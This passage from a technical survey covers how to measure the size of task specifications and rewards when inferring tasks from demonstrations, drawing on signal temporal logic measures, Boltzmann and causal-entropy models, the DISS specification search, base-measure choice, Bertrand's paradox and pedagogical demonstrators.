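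Suppose a signal stays at 20 degrees except for a brief bump of half a degree. By making the bumps ever shorter, we can construct infinitely many such signals with bumps at separate moments. Around each one, we can collect all the signals that stay less than a quarter of a degree from it. These collections do not overlap, they all fit inside the one-degree band, and they have the same size because each is a shifted copy of the others. If that size were positive, the band would be infinitely large, so the size must be zero. Since a sequence of such collections can cover every possible signal, every set of signals has size zero.

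In *A kernel function for Signal Temporal Logic formulae*, Bortolussi, Gallo and Nenzi (2020) point out that signals have no standard measure unless we reduce each one to readings at a fixed list of times. A uniform measure then exists, but the size of a rule depends on the number of readings. If each reading is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the rule "stay below 0.9" has a size of 35% with ten readings and 0.003% with a hundred. The size shrinks this quickly because the readings are independent of one another, whereas a real temperature hardly changes in a thousandth of a second. A learner therefore has to choose a random process that generates whole signals, and the size of a rule is the probability that a signal from this process satisfies it.

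### A measure that favours simple signals

Bortolussi and colleagues built such a process for signal temporal logic. They wanted two formulas that disagree about simple signals to count as further apart than two that disagree only about complicated ones. Their process therefore makes a signal less likely the more it moves up and down. Bortolussi, Gallo and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic*, generate each signal as follows:

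1. Draw a starting value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Draw another number from the same distribution and square it. This is the total variation, the total distance that the signal will travel up and down.
3. Divide the total variation at random among 100 time steps.
4. Choose at random whether the signal starts by rising or falling. At each step, reverse the direction with probability 0.1.
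5. Join the resulting values with straight lines.

A signal with only four steps might start at 0.5 and have a total variation of 2, divided into changes of 0.3, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. If it rises twice and then falls twice, its values are 0.5, 0.8, 1.6, 1.1 and 0.7.

Large movements are rare under this measure, and only 0.3% of signals have a total variation above 9. But some signals that people would call simple are also rare. A signal reverses direction about ten times in 100 steps, so one that only rises or only falls appears about once in 34,000 draws. A learner that used this measure would therefore treat "never slow down" as an extremely strict rule.

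The researchers used the measure to predict how well a system satisfies a formula from its results on other formulas, without running the system again. They drew 10,000 signals and computed every formula's margin, or robustness, on each one. Two formulas count as similar if their margins tend to be large and have the same sign on the same signals. The researchers then trained a standard regression method on 1,000 random formulas with known results and used it to predict the results for others.

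In more than 96% of cases, the program correctly predicted whether an individual signal satisfied a formula. It also predicted the probability that a random signal satisfies a formula, which is the formula's size under this measure. For signals with three components, the median error was 0.8% of the true probability, but the error exceeded 59% in 5% of cases and 80 times the true value in 1%. The largest errors occurred for formulas with probabilities close to zero.

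Those are the strict rules that the size principle favours, so these predictions are a poor basis for inferring tasks. The median absolute error was 0.003. If a rule has a true size of 0.001 and the program predicts 0.004, the likelihood of ten demonstrations is too low by a factor of about a million. It would be safer to draw more signals and count how many satisfy the rule.

The measure also helped with predictions about other random processes. Bortolussi and colleagues simulated three standard models, called Immigration, Isomerization and Transcription, and rescaled the signals to match the range of their own. They squeezed each formula's margins into the range from −1 to 1, to limit the effect of extreme values, and then predicted the average. The median errors were 1.6%, 2.6% and 7%. Similarities based on the general measure also gave better predictions than similarities based on each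 model's own signals. The researchers attribute this to the wider variety of signals that their measure covers, which makes it easier to tell formulas apart. These results are evidence that the measure is good for comparing formulas, but they do not show that it assigns the right sizes for inferring a task.

A few hundred training formulas were enough for fairly accurate predictions, but the theoretical guarantee is much weaker. For yes-or-no predictions, it would take about 650,000 formulas to ensure, with 95% confidence, that accuracy on new formulas is at most five percentage points below accuracy on the training set.

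Ferfoglia, Silvetti and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Concept Learning over Time Series via Temporal Logic Semantics*, use a measure on signals in the same way to classify recordings and explain the results. They represent a recording by a function that is close to 1 for signals very similar to the recording and close to −1 for signals far from it. To score how well a formula describes the recording, they average the product of this function and the formula's margin over random signals. They can then explain a classification with a short list of formulas, such as one stating that the signal never exceeded a certain limit. They describe their early results as competitive but give no figures, and they plan to test the classifier on a public archive of more than 140 classification tasks.

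## Tasks given by a reward instead of a yes-or-no rule

Success at many tasks is a matter of degree. For a delivery robot, a fast delivery is better than a slow one, even if both arrive. A reward expresses this by giving every behaviour a number. It doesn't divide behaviours into those that satisfy the task and those that don't, so to apply the size principle, a learner needs another way to measure how much a reward allows.

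### Counting above a threshold

Suppose the four-step robot earns one point for each step on a charger. A threshold turns this reward into a yes-or-no rule.

| Points required | Behaviours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 100% |
| 1 | 65 | 80% |
| 2 | 33 | 41% |
| 3 | 9 | 11% |
| 4 | 1 | 1% |

A learner can treat each threshold as a candidate task. Three demonstrations that score 2, 3 and 4 rule out any threshold above 2, and favour "at least 2" over "at least 1" by (65/33)³, or 7.6 to 1. The best-fitting threshold is always the lowest score in the data, so one clumsy demonstration can determine it. The rule "at least 2" also treats scores of 2 and 4 as equally good.

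An automaton can count these behaviours if its states also record the points so far. This takes little computation when the rewards are small whole numbers. When the rewards have many digits, the number of possible totals can multiply with every step, and counting the behaviours above a threshold is #P-hard. *The Odds of Staying on Budget* (2014) studies the version with random outcomes, where the problem is to decide whether a process keeps its total cost within a budget with at least a given probability. *Efficient Quantile Computation in Markov Chains via Counting Problems for Parikh Images* (2016) treats the reverse problem, finding the smallest budget that achieves a given probability, as a counting problem too.

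### The normalising sum as a soft size

The second approach keeps the whole reward and uses the Boltzmann model, in which better behaviours are exponentially likelier:

P(ξ | R) = e^(b·R(ξ)) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(b·R(ξ′)).

Z is the sum of e^(bR) over all behaviours, where R is the reward and b is how strongly the agent prefers reward. In the robot's case, each of the four steps contributes a factor of e^b for a charger or 1 for either other tile, so Z = (2 + e^b)⁴. The largest term, for four chargers, is e^(4b). Dividing Z by this term gives (1 + 2e^(−b))⁴, which we can call the soft size.

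| b | Soft size | Probability of four chargers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81 | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 4.2% |
| 1 | 9.1 | 11% |
| 2 | 2.6 | 38% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 68% |

An agent with b = 0 ignores the reward, so all 81 behaviours count fully. As b grows, the soft size falls towards 1, because only one behaviour has the top score. A top-scoring behaviour has probability 1 divided by the soft size, just as a satisfying behaviour has probability 1/|φ| under strong sampling.

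Ordinary counts are a special case. If the reward is 1 for behaviours that satisfy φ and 0 for the rest, the soft size is

|φ| + (81 − |φ|) · e^(−b).

Each violating behaviour counts as a fraction of a satisfying one, and the fraction vanishes as b grows. For "reach a charger and never touch lava", the soft size is 39.3 at b = 1 and 15.4 at b = 5, close to the exact count of 15. (This is the likelihood that tolerates a demonstrator's slips, with b in place of λ.)

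The size principle still applies, but a demonstration's score now matters as well. At b = 1, a reward of one point per step on a charger has a soft size of 9.1, and a reward of one point per step off lava has a soft size of 31.4. A run with four chargers gets the top score under both rewards, so it favours the first by 3.5 to 1. A run with two chargers and two plain tiles scores two points below the top under the first reward but gets the top score under the second, so it favours the second by 2.1 to 1. Doubling every point has the same effect as doubling b, so a reward has a definite soft size only once someone fixes its scale.

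### Why the sum is as hard as a count

Anyone who could compute Z for every reward could count the solutions of any Boolean formula. Give each solution a reward of 1 and everything else 0. With N assignments in total,

Z = N + |φ| · (e^b − 1),

and solving for |φ| gives the count. For large b, even a rough estimate would be too powerful. If e^b is greater than N, a single solution at least doubles Z, so an estimate could reveal whether the formula has any solution at all.

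As with counts, some cases are easy. If rewards add up step by step and every action has a certain result, a table of "soft values" is enough:

V(s) = ln Σ exp(b · r(s, a) + V(s′)).

The sum is over the actions a available in state s, r is the reward for that step, and s′ is the next state. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) shows that Z is then e raised to the soft value of the starting state. At b = 1, each of the robot's steps adds ln(2 + e) ≈ 1.55 to the soft value, so four steps give Z = e^6.21, or about 496. The table needs an entry for every state, which is impossible for a robot with many joints or a camera.

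### How reward inference estimates it

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls Z the main computational challenge of the maximum-entropy version. The usual remedy is importance sampling, which weights each sampled behaviour ξ by e^(b·R(ξ))/q(ξ). In guided cost learning, a 2016 method explained by Gleave and Toyer, the sampling distribution q is a policy. After each change to the estimated reward, the program trains this policy a little further to earn that reward while keeping its behaviour varied. The samples then come mostly from behaviours that contribute a lot to Z, and the program does not have to solve the whole planning problem for each new reward.

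Recent methods either approximate the sum Z or avoid it. *rePIRL* (2026) learns a reward for a language model's reasoning steps and approximates Z with samples from a policy that it trains at the same time. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) sums over only the demonstration and a small set of generated trajectories. Such a sum depends on which trajectories the program generated, so it measures how far the demonstration stands out from them more than how much the task allows. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) avoids the sum by training a model to estimate the probability of each goal directly from a demonstration.

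Bayesian methods need extra computation because they infer a distribution over rewards. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) notes that evaluating the likelihood of each sampled reward requires planning. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by learning a distribution over Q-values instead. A Q-value is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action and then acts optimally. A short equation recovers the reward from the Q-values. Their method learned from demonstrations in gridworlds, driving and landing simulations, and two Atari games, including directly from screen images.

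Their likelihood also replaces the sum over behaviours with a small sum over the actions available at each state. It therefore depends on how many good options the agent had at each step, and no single number for the whole task replaces |φ|. For example, if an agent of this kind never errs and its task is "both", each run that starts on a charger has probability 1/16, because two tiles are acceptable at every step. The run that stays on plain tiles for three steps has probability 1/8, because only a charger is acceptable at the fourth. Strong sampling gives each of these runs probability 1/15.

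### The same sum in training language models

Some methods train a language model to give answers with probability proportional to e^(r/β) times their probability under a reference model, where r is an answer's reward and 1/β plays the part of b. The normalising sum is then an average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's answers. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that it depends only on how the rewards are distributed. The same is true of the robot, for which

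Z = 16 + 32e^b + 24e^(2b) + 8e^(3b) + e^(4b),

so the threshold counts determine the soft size at every b.

Matrenok and colleagues also calculate that plain sampling needs about 10⁴⁰ samples for a usable estimate if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1. Most of the sum comes from answers about ten standard deviations above average, and only about one answer in 10²³ scores that high.

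They avoid this problem by replacing each reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. For any continuous reward, the quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the sum Z is exactly β(e^(1/β) − 1), or about 2,200 for β = 0.1. A learner that compared rewards after this replacement would get the same Z for all of them. Size would still affect the comparison, because a demonstration's quantile is 1 minus the share of behaviours that score higher than it, and finding that share means counting the behaviours above a threshold.

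Other work in this area does not need an accurate sum. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, found that replacing a learned estimate of Z with random noise left average accuracy about the same, at 36.2% compared with 35.6%. They then replaced it with an average over the answers already sampled for each question. Because this method averages logarithms, its estimate is too low unless the model already matches its target. With uniform draws, it would give the robot's soft size at b = 1 as 5.6 instead of 9.1, making the likelihood of ten top-scoring demonstrations about 120 times too high. The error is tolerable in training because it is the same for every answer to a question, but it is not tolerable for a learner that compares rewards.

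*Beyond Normalization* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned Z to estimate how often a model answers a question correctly. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for others, the true sum is 1 − p + p · e^(1/β), where p is the share of correct answers, so either number can be calculated from the other. The paper uses the formula p ≈ β ln Z, which works for the learned value because each update barely changes the model. The formula would not work for the true sum, since it would give 0.93 when p = 0.5 and β = 0.1.

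### An agent that foresees its luck

When actions have random outcomes, the plain maximum-entropy model weights each behaviour by e^(b·R) times the probability of those outcomes. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a choice between a safe route to a goal and a shortcut that leads to the goal half the time and to a disaster otherwise. The goal has reward 1 and the disaster −100. At b = 1, ignoring any penalty for delay, the safe route has weight e, the successful shortcut has weight e/2, and the disaster has almost none. The model therefore predicts that the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time and almost never meets the disaster, although half of all shortcuts end in it. An agent could only do this if it knew beforehand how the shortcut would turn out.

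The mistake is that the model values a gamble by taking the logarithm of the average of e^V over the possible outcomes, where V is an outcome's soft value. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains that one excellent outcome then dominates the result, even if terrible ones are likely. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the mistake to an implicit assumption that the agent can influence chance.

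Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia replace plain entropy with causal entropy, which measures how random the agent's choices are when each may depend only on what has already happened. Among all policies with a given success rate, they pick the one with the highest causal entropy. They compute it backwards from the end of the run:

- At the end, V is b if the run satisfies the specification and 0 otherwise.
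- At a chance event, the value Q of the action that led there is the plain average of V over the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- At a choice, V = ln Σ e^Q, summed over the actions, and the agent takes each action with probability e^(Q − V).

A binary search finds the b that gives the required success rate. (One sentence in the paper swaps the operations for choices and chance events, but the equations are right.)

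Suppose the specification is "reach the goal" on the same map, and the agent succeeds nine times in ten.

| Run | Random actions | Plain entropy | Causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| Shortcut, lucky | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| Shortcut, unlucky | 25% | 10% | 10% |

Under plain entropy, three quarters of the shortcuts succeed, which the map makes impossible. Under causal entropy, half do.

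The table also shows why the likelihood no longer comes from a simple count. Plain entropy makes both successful runs 1.2 times as likely as random actions do, which is the success rate divided by the random-satisfaction probability, 0.9/0.75. Causal entropy makes the safe route 1.6 times as likely, and both the lucky and unlucky shortcuts 0.4 times as likely, because the agent made the same choice in both. Under causal entropy, the likelihood depends on how good each choice was when the agent made it, which the size of the satisfying set does not determine. Without random outcomes, the average has only one term and the two models agree, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes.

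### Fitting the calculation into a diagram

Done directly, the backward calculation has to cover every possible history, or about a billion for ten steps with four actions and two outcomes each. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia run it on a binary decision diagram instead. Where the diagram leaves out a choice between two equal options, the calculation still adds ln 2 to the value, while an omitted coin flip adds nothing. They prove that the number of nodes is at most

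τ · (log₂|A| + c) · 2^c · |A| · |S| · |S_φ|,

where τ is the number of steps, c is the number of coin flips used to imitate chance at each step, and |A|, |S| and |S_φ| are the numbers of actions, map states and automaton states. The bound grows only linearly with the length of the run.

The experiment used a grid of 64 tiles where the agent slipped one time in 32. Six demonstrations showed the familiar recharging task with a limit of ten steps, and none were labelled as successes or failures. One demonstrator kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. The scores below are log-likelihoods relative to *true*, in nats.

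| Specification | Nodes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anything goes | 1 | 0 |
| Avoid lava | 1,797 | −22 |
| Recharge | 1,628 | 5 |
| Don't recharge while wet | 850 | −10 |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 523 | 4 |
| Avoid lava, don't recharge while wet | 1,913 | −2 |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 1,842 | 15 |
| All three | 577 | 27 |

The full task leads by 12 nats, or about 160,000 to 1, despite the failed run, but the comparison covered only eight candidates, all made from the parts of the right answer. The diagrams are far smaller than the bound of about 570,000 nodes per automaton state, and each took two seconds or less to build.

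The score for "avoid lava" is negative, which could not happen under the earlier likelihood. Every demonstration avoided lava, yet the rule explains them far worse than random actions do. An agent that cared only about lava would probably have kept well away from it, while these demonstrators went past it to reach a charger. The shortcut that let the 2018 search skip most size computations also no longer works, because "avoid lava" scores lower than "anything goes" even though it is a subset and the same six demonstrations satisfy both.

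In another test, the only demonstration was a failed attempt to reach a charger without touching lava. The plain model ranked the actual task below "avoid lava", "recharge" and the trivial rule *true*. In that model, a failed run counts against every rule it breaks and, for a given success rate, counts most against the strictest. The causal model made the actual task more than three times as likely as each of the others, because it allows for sensible choices followed by bad luck.

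### Searching without a list of candidates

Both experiments started from a short list of rules. The method in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS; Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) instead searches among all DFAs over a given set of tile colours, of which there are infinitely many. It looks for a task with a low sum of the automaton's description length and the "surprise" of the demonstrations, which is their negative log-likelihood under the causal model. The description length acts as a prior against automata that merely list the data.

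DISS repeats three steps:

1. Pick a small automaton that agrees with a set of labelled example runs. The set starts out empty.
2. Compute how an agent with that task would behave, and find a point where the demonstrator's choice is surprising.
3. Generate a run that departs from the demonstration there, and add it to the examples with the opposite of its current label.

Suppose the current guess is "avoid lava and recharge", and the demonstrator slips into water, then detours to a drying tile. The detour is surprising because a direct route to the charger was available. DISS labels the direct route a failure, and the next automaton must also classify it as one. The search occasionally accepts a worse automaton to avoid getting stuck, and every ten rounds it returns to one of the best automata it has found.

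In one experiment, DISS started with a single unfinished demonstration and the information that the task included recharging and avoiding lava. It found a probable automaton with the drying rule in fewer than six rounds. In the other, it started with two complete demonstrations and without that information. It learned the drying rule again, and after about 15 rounds it also learned that touching lava means permanent failure. In both experiments it found better automata sooner than a search in order of description length or a version that chose its departure points at random. The runs took about six and nine minutes, mostly spent computing the agent's behaviour for each new automaton.

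DISS originally assumed that no two actions have the same effect. If the last action of a successful demonstration has a duplicate, the method may label the demonstration a failure. The researchers therefore added a version that treats actions as identical until a candidate task distinguishes between them.

The learned automata also differed from the true one in places, partly because some differences could not affect what an agent would do on that map within 15 steps. For example, if a task forbids lava but the map has none, no demonstration on that map can show that lava is forbidden.

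## Choosing the base measure

Every size, soft or exact, depends on the base measure, the learner's initial weighting of all behaviours. Counting gives the robot's 81 four-step behaviours equal weight, so "never touch lava" has a size of 0.20 and "reach a charger" has a size of 0.80. Suppose we instead weight behaviours by how often a robot moving at random produces them, and that this robot meets lava at 10% of steps, a charger at another 10%, and plain tiles otherwise. It avoids lava for four steps with probability 0.9⁴, or 0.66, and reaches a charger with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 0.34, so "reach a charger" is now the stricter rule.

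The table shows what this does to the posterior after three demonstrations that satisfy every candidate, starting from equal priors.

| Specification | Size, equal weights | Size, rare lava and chargers | Posterior, equal weights | Posterior, rare lava and chargers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.19 | 0.25 | 54% | 70% |
| Avoid lava | 0.20 | 0.66 | 45% | 4% |
| Reach a charger | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.7% | 26% |
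| Anything goes | 1 | 1 | 0.3% | 1% |

"Both" ranks first under either measure, but the runner-up changes. Without "both" as a candidate, equal weights would favour "avoid lava" over "reach a charger" by 67 to 1, while the other measure would favour "reach a charger" by 7 to 1. If lava and chargers are equally common, the order reverses when each appears at fewer than about 16% of steps. The order also depends on the length of the run. When each appears at 10% of steps, "avoid lava" is again the smaller set for runs of seven or more steps.

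### What researchers have chosen

Íncer Romeo and colleagues give all behaviours equal weight because they have no prior reason to prefer any of them. Shah and colleagues justify their clause count the same way, but it gives "reach a charger" a size of 1/2 instead of 65/81 because it gives equal weight to combinations of true and false clauses rather than to behaviours.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use uniformly random actions in the actual environment. If lava covers one corner of a map, a robot acting at random seldom gets there, so behaviours that touch lava get little weight. This measure takes the map into account, but adding a duplicate "wait" action can still change the sizes.

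*A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* rejects probabilities because they "depend on arbitrary parameters" that may not reflect how weak a formula is. It uses a measure based on Hausdorff dimension instead, which needs only the formula and its vocabulary. The choice of vocabulary affects the result because the dimension treats all the symbols that can occur at a step alike. With a single kind of plain tile, "always stay on plain tiles" has dimension 0 and "never touch a plain tile" has 0.63. With five kinds, the order reverses, and the dimensions are 0.83 and 0.36. This dependence on vocabulary may be acceptable for comparing assumptions about a controller's environment, where there is no demonstrator whose behaviour a probability could misrepresent.

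Bortolussi and colleagues give more weight to simple signals, and they accept that any measure on signals expresses how important each signal is. They defined their measure as a sampling procedure partly because they planned to estimate averages from random draws. A learner can reasonably prefer simple behaviours if demonstrators usually move in simple ways.

The base measure can also come from the demonstrator's own habits. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare demonstrations with what the same kind of agent would do if a suspected rule did not exist. They suggest learning this default behaviour from earlier observations where possible. For example, to detect an obstacle from how people walk around it, they first learned how people walk through the empty space.

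### Bertrand's chord

Equal weighting relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when we know of no reason to favour one. In the late 1880s the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem that shows how ambiguous this can be. Draw a chord, a straight line between two points on a circle, at random. How likely is it to be longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits inside the circle? The answer depends on how we draw the chord:

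- If we fix one end and pick the direction uniformly, long chords take up 60 of the 180 degrees, so the probability is 1/3.
- If we pick a radius and then a midpoint uniformly along it, the chord is long when the midpoint lies in the inner half, so the probability is 1/2.
- If we pick the midpoint uniformly from the area of the circle, the chord is long when the midpoint falls in an inner circle with a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

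In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) replied that what the question leaves out determines the answer. The question does not mention the circle's orientation, size or exact position, so if it has a unique answer, the answer cannot depend on them. Because orientation doesn't matter, the density of chord midpoints can depend only on their distance r from the centre. Because size doesn't matter, the density must be proportional to r^(q−2) for some constant q, which rules out the answer 1/3. The answer 1/2 corresponds to q = 1 and 1/4 to q = 2. Because exact position doesn't matter, q must be 1, so the probability is 1/2. Jaynes and Charles Tyler tested this by tossing broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and the chord lengths from 128 successful tosses fitted the prediction closely.

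Jaynes concluded that we should apply indifference to problems instead of events. If two people face problems that look the same to them, they should assign the same probabilities. He could not see how to do this in every case. In his example, a mixture of water and wine is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. The answer is 1/2 if the share of wine is uniform and 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is uniform. Jaynes suspected that the problem leaves so much unspecified that no answer could satisfy every symmetry.

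Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, objects that Jaynes answered a narrower question than the one Bertrand asked, so the paradox still refutes a general principle of indifference. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, shows that the same symmetries can yield all three of Bertrand's answers. Jaynes pictured long straws that fall without regard to the circle, so one straw can cross two overlapping circles and form chords with different midpoints. If chords are selected by another procedure, the requirement that position should not matter gives a different equation. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that indifference alone requires only rotational symmetry, which is compatible with any answer from 0 to 1.

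The robot's tiles raise the same difficulty. Suppose we know nothing that distinguishes chargers, lava and plain tiles, so swapping their names should not change the base measure. If we may swap the names separately at each step, all 81 behaviours must have equal weight. If we may only swap them for the whole run, many measures qualify. Under one of them, the robot starts on a random kind of tile and stays on that kind, so it avoids lava with probability 2/3 and reaches a charger with probability 1/3, which reverses the order. The order also reverses if the robot starts on a random kind, stays on the same kind with a probability above about 82% at each step, and otherwise moves to either of the other kinds with equal probability.

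Richard von Mises, whom Jaynes quotes, held that the right distribution for such problems "is a question of fact" about how someone throws the needles. Jaynes likewise explained that his prediction holds if the thrower lacks the skill to produce different patterns on neighbouring circles, and he accepted that a precise enough machine could produce any distribution of chords. People who demonstrate a task have a lot of control over what they do, so symmetry is a weak guide to their behaviour.

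### From default behaviour to size

The case for using the demonstrator's own habits has two premises:

1. A likelihood is the probability of the demonstrations given the task.
2. A demonstrator carries out a task by restricting default behaviour to what the task allows. Forbidden behaviours stop, and the odds between any two permitted behaviours stay the same.

Let u(ξ) be the probability of behaviour ξ by default, and u(φ) the total for all behaviours that satisfy φ. By the second premise, a satisfying behaviour has probability

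P(ξ | φ) = u(ξ)/u(φ).

Suppose the demonstrator samples from their default behaviour, restricted to behaviours that satisfy the specification φ. The likelihood of one demonstration is then its probability under the default distribution divided by u(φ), the total probability of the behaviours that satisfy φ. The numerator is the same for every candidate specification that fits the demonstration, so it cancels, and only u(φ) affects the comparison. The base measure is therefore the distribution of the demonstrator's default behaviour. Whether a learner has the right distribution is an empirical question that symmetry arguments cannot settle.

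Scobee and Sastry reach the same formula using a Boltzmann model with a known reward, such as a penalty for delay, as the default. A constraint removes the forbidden paths and leaves the relative weights of the others unchanged. If all constraints are equally plausible beforehand, the most likely one is the one that removes the most default probability without forbidding any demonstrated path. Equal weighting is the special case where every path has the same reward.

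Their example of a constraint is a speed limit. A generic model of driving might allow speeds of up to 500 km/h, while drivers on a particular road never exceed 100. If drivers would otherwise often exceed 100, a limit of 100 removes a lot of default probability, and a few trips are good evidence for it. If they would rarely exceed 100 anyway, the same trips are hardly evidence for a limit. Counting the speeds the model allows cannot distinguish these cases.

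The choice of base measure can matter a lot. In 67 of the 71 dinner-table demonstrations, the fork is placed before the spoon. If random placement puts the fork first half the time, the failure-tolerant score gives "fork before spoon" a lead of about 34 nats over having no rule. If people instead put the fork first 67 times in 71 out of habit, the demonstrations satisfy the rule exactly as often as default behaviour does, and the lead is zero. But then, if someone really did require the fork to go first, we could not tell from these demonstrations.

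### Where the premises can fail

The first premise only states what a likelihood is, so a Bayesian learner can hardly reject it. But it does not apply to every use of size. For example, an engineer who wants a weak assumption for a controller is not explaining anybody's behaviour and may reasonably use another measure. The probability also has to reflect how someone selected the data, and under weak sampling, size cancels out regardless of the base measure.

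The second premise is a substantial claim about people. It holds for a demonstrator who acts out of habit, discards any run that breaks the rule, and tries again. It also describes the smallest possible change from habit. For any distribution p over behaviours that satisfy φ,

D(p‖u) = D(p‖u_φ) − ln u(φ),

where D is the information gain and u_φ is the default restricted to φ. The first term on the right is zero only when p is u_φ, so restriction departs least from the default, by −ln u(φ). With rare lava and chargers, this is 0.4 nats for "avoid lava", 1.1 for "reach a charger" and 1.4 for "both".

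People may change their behaviour more than a rule requires. Someone told to avoid lava might keep two tiles away from it, which makes routes along the edge rarer relative to distant ones, although the rule permits both. An experimenter could test the premise that people change only as much as they have to by checking whether the odds between two permitted routes stay the same after people learn the rule.

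Random outcomes cause another problem, because restricting behaviours to successful ones restricts chance outcomes as well as the agent's choices, as in the example of the risky shortcut. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia note that such a model still suits an agent that commits to all its actions in advance. For other agents, *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) keeps much of the simplicity. Each candidate constraint still changes the likelihood of all demonstrations from a given starting state by the same factor, so the learner can compare candidates by that factor.

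Scobee and Sastry's method learns a constraint only if every demonstration satisfies it, so one mistake can make it learn a looser rule. The likelihood used by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues allows for mistakes by keeping the default odds between any two successes and between any two failures.

### Teachers who choose informative examples

A more serious objection is that teachers do not pick examples at random. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues) compares two sets of examples of even numbers, {2, 2, 2} and {2, 18, 202}. Random draws with replacement are equally likely to produce either set, but a helpful teacher would choose the second, because the first suggests that the concept is "the number 2".

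In their model, the teacher considers what an observer would infer from each demonstration and picks one with probability

P(ξ | φ) ∝ P_obs(φ | ξ)^α.

P_obs is the observer's posterior, and α sets how strongly the teacher favours convincing demonstrations. At α = 0 the teacher picks at random.

For yes-or-no tasks, this changes the base measure but keeps the formula u(ξ)/u(φ). Suppose the observer expects strong sampling and starts with equal priors. The observer's posterior for φ is then 1/|φ| divided by m(ξ), the sum of 1/|φ′| over all candidates φ′ that ξ satisfies. Since 1/|φ| is the same for every demonstration of φ, it cancels, and the teacher's probabilities are

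P(ξ | φ) = v(ξ)/v(φ), where v(ξ) = m(ξ)^(−α)

and v(φ) is the sum of v over the behaviours that satisfy φ. A behaviour gets more weight if fewer candidates can explain it, particularly small ones. The table gives the weights for the robot's four candidate tasks at α = 1, with equal weights in the observer's model.

| Kind of run | Number of runs | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches a charger and avoids lava | 15 | 6.4 |
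| Stays on plain tiles | 1 | 13.4 |
| Reaches a charger and touches lava | 50 | 36.1 |
| Touches lava and never reaches a charger | 15 | 81 |

Someone teaching "reach a charger" would touch lava in 95% of demonstrations, to show that it is allowed, compared with 77% for someone choosing at random. A demonstration that avoids lava therefore favours "both" over "reach a charger" by 20 to 1, compared with 4.3 to 1 using the ordinary sizes. A learner who ignores the fact that the demonstrator is teaching would still favour "both", but with too little confidence.

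The teacher's measure depends on which alternatives the teacher thinks the observer is considering, so the learner can no longer fix it before looking at the tasks, or discover it by watching the teacher's habits. If the teacher chooses several demonstrations together, as with the even numbers, they are not independent, and the learner cannot multiply their separate likelihoods.

The observer might also allow for the teacher's strategy, and the teacher might allow for that in turn. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) describes the limit of this process for a table of probabilities with a row for each example and a column for each concept. The limit is the only table that keeps the original's cross-ratios and whose rows and columns all sum to 1. A cross-ratio compares the odds between two concepts given one example with the same odds given another. When demonstrators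 restrict default behaviour, these odds are equal for any two demonstrations that satisfy both tasks, and they remain equal to each other in the limit. The limit therefore still assigns one weight to each behaviour and one to each task, but the repeated reasoning changes both.

Ho and colleagues tested whether people teach like this. In one experiment, 60 people recruited online moved to one of three goals on a grid. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others for helping a partner work out where it was. In three trials with a given goal, those helping a partner took a path that distinguished that goal from the others 1.8 times on average, compared with 1.05 times for those rewarded only for reaching it.

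In a second experiment, another 60 people crossed a grid where some colours of tile were safe and others lost them points. People who were showing someone the task visited a greater variety of coloured tiles than people who were only doing it. They also revisited places 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 times for the others. A standard algorithm that assumed everyone was only doing the task inferred the rewards more accurately from the demonstrations of people who were showing it. So an algorithm that ignores the difference may still infer the rewards, but its probabilities will be wrong. If accurate probabilities matter, it should take into account whether the person was teaching.

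### What holds under every measure

If every behaviour that satisfies A also satisfies B, A is no larger than B under any base measure. This is because u(B) equals u(A) plus the weight of the behaviours that satisfy only B, and weights cannot be negative. When all the demonstrations satisfy both rules, A's likelihood is therefore at least as high as B's. This is why "both" came first under each measure in the opening example.

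Suppose the demonstrator never makes a mistake, and the demonstrations eventually include every behaviour that the true task allows. Eventually, only the true task and its supersets will fit all the demonstrations, and by the first result no superset has a higher likelihood than the true task. If each superset also allows extra behaviour with positive weight, its odds relative to the true task shrink exponentially with the number of demonstrations. A learner with a finite list of candidates that includes the true task will then find it even with the wrong base measure.

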